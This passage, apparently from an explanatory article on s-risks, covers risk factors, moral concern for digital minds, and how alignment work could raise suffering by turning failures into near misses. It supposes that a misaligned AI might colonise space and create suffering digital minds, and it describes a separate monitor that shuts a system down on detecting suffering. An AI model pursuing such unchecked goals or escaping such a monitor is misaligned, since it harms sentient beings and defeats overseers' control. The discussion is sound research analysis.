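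All these measures require some idea of how an s-risk would come about. Broader work tries to reduce risk factors, which are conditions that make many s-risks more likely. A doctor can tell a patient to stop smoking without knowing which disease it would have caused. Baumann thinks research on s-risks needs such factors to arrive at practical measures. His examples of projects that would be good in many scenarios are improving the political system and reducing malevolence. Brauner and Grosse-Holz see promoting global coordination and peace as a promising way to prevent dystopias, which would also reduce extinction risk. But many people already work on better government and peace, and it is hard to tell how much another project would change the chance of an astronomical catastrophe. CRS's plan to hire researchers in AI or space governance falls between the two approaches, because it targets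 specific fields, but good rules there could prevent several kinds of s-risk.

Another broad aim is to get people to care about the beings that AI might affect. Tremlett (2026), in *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*, announced a March 2026 debate on whether a world where AI goes well for humans will, by default, go well for other sentient beings. If not, an AI that faithfully serves human wishes could still run factory farms or create programs that suffer. Legal protection for digital minds, which *Beyond Existential Risk* lists among the matters that could soon be locked in, would address this directly.

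### When safety work backfires

Alignment research could increase suffering if it turns complete failures into near misses. Suppose that a research programme makes complete failure ten percentage points less likely. Eight of these points go to success and two to near misses. If success involves no suffering, failure involves 10 units and a near miss involves *N*, the change in expected suffering is

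−0.10 × 10 + 0.02 × *N*.

The programme increases suffering if *N* is above 50, that is, if a near miss is more than five times as bad as failure. If failure involves no suffering, the programme increases suffering if a near miss involves any.

Much therefore depends on what a completely misaligned AI would do. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that it would probably colonise space too, and that it might create many digital minds as tools without caring about their welfare. They think this gives people who are pessimistic about the future an extra reason to support alignment research. DiGiovanni very tentatively finds it plausible that such an AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans would. Both sides could accept the calculation above and still disagree about whether to fund the programme.

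Some alignment work avoids this dispute by making near misses less likely or less harmful. If a programmer accidentally reversed the signs in an AI system designed to maximise happiness minus 1,000 times suffering, the system would try to create as much suffering as possible. A system designed to make paperclips would, with the same error, only avoid making them. Developers could reduce the danger by leaving suffering out of the main goal and having a separate monitor shut the system down when it detects suffering. A fault in the monitor might stop useful work or let some suffering continue, but it wouldn't make the system try to cause more.

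The drawback of this protection is that the main goal gives no weight to suffering, so everything depends on the monitor detecting pain in any worker programs the system creates. Nobody yet knows how to test a program for pain, so research on digital sentience is part of the same problem.
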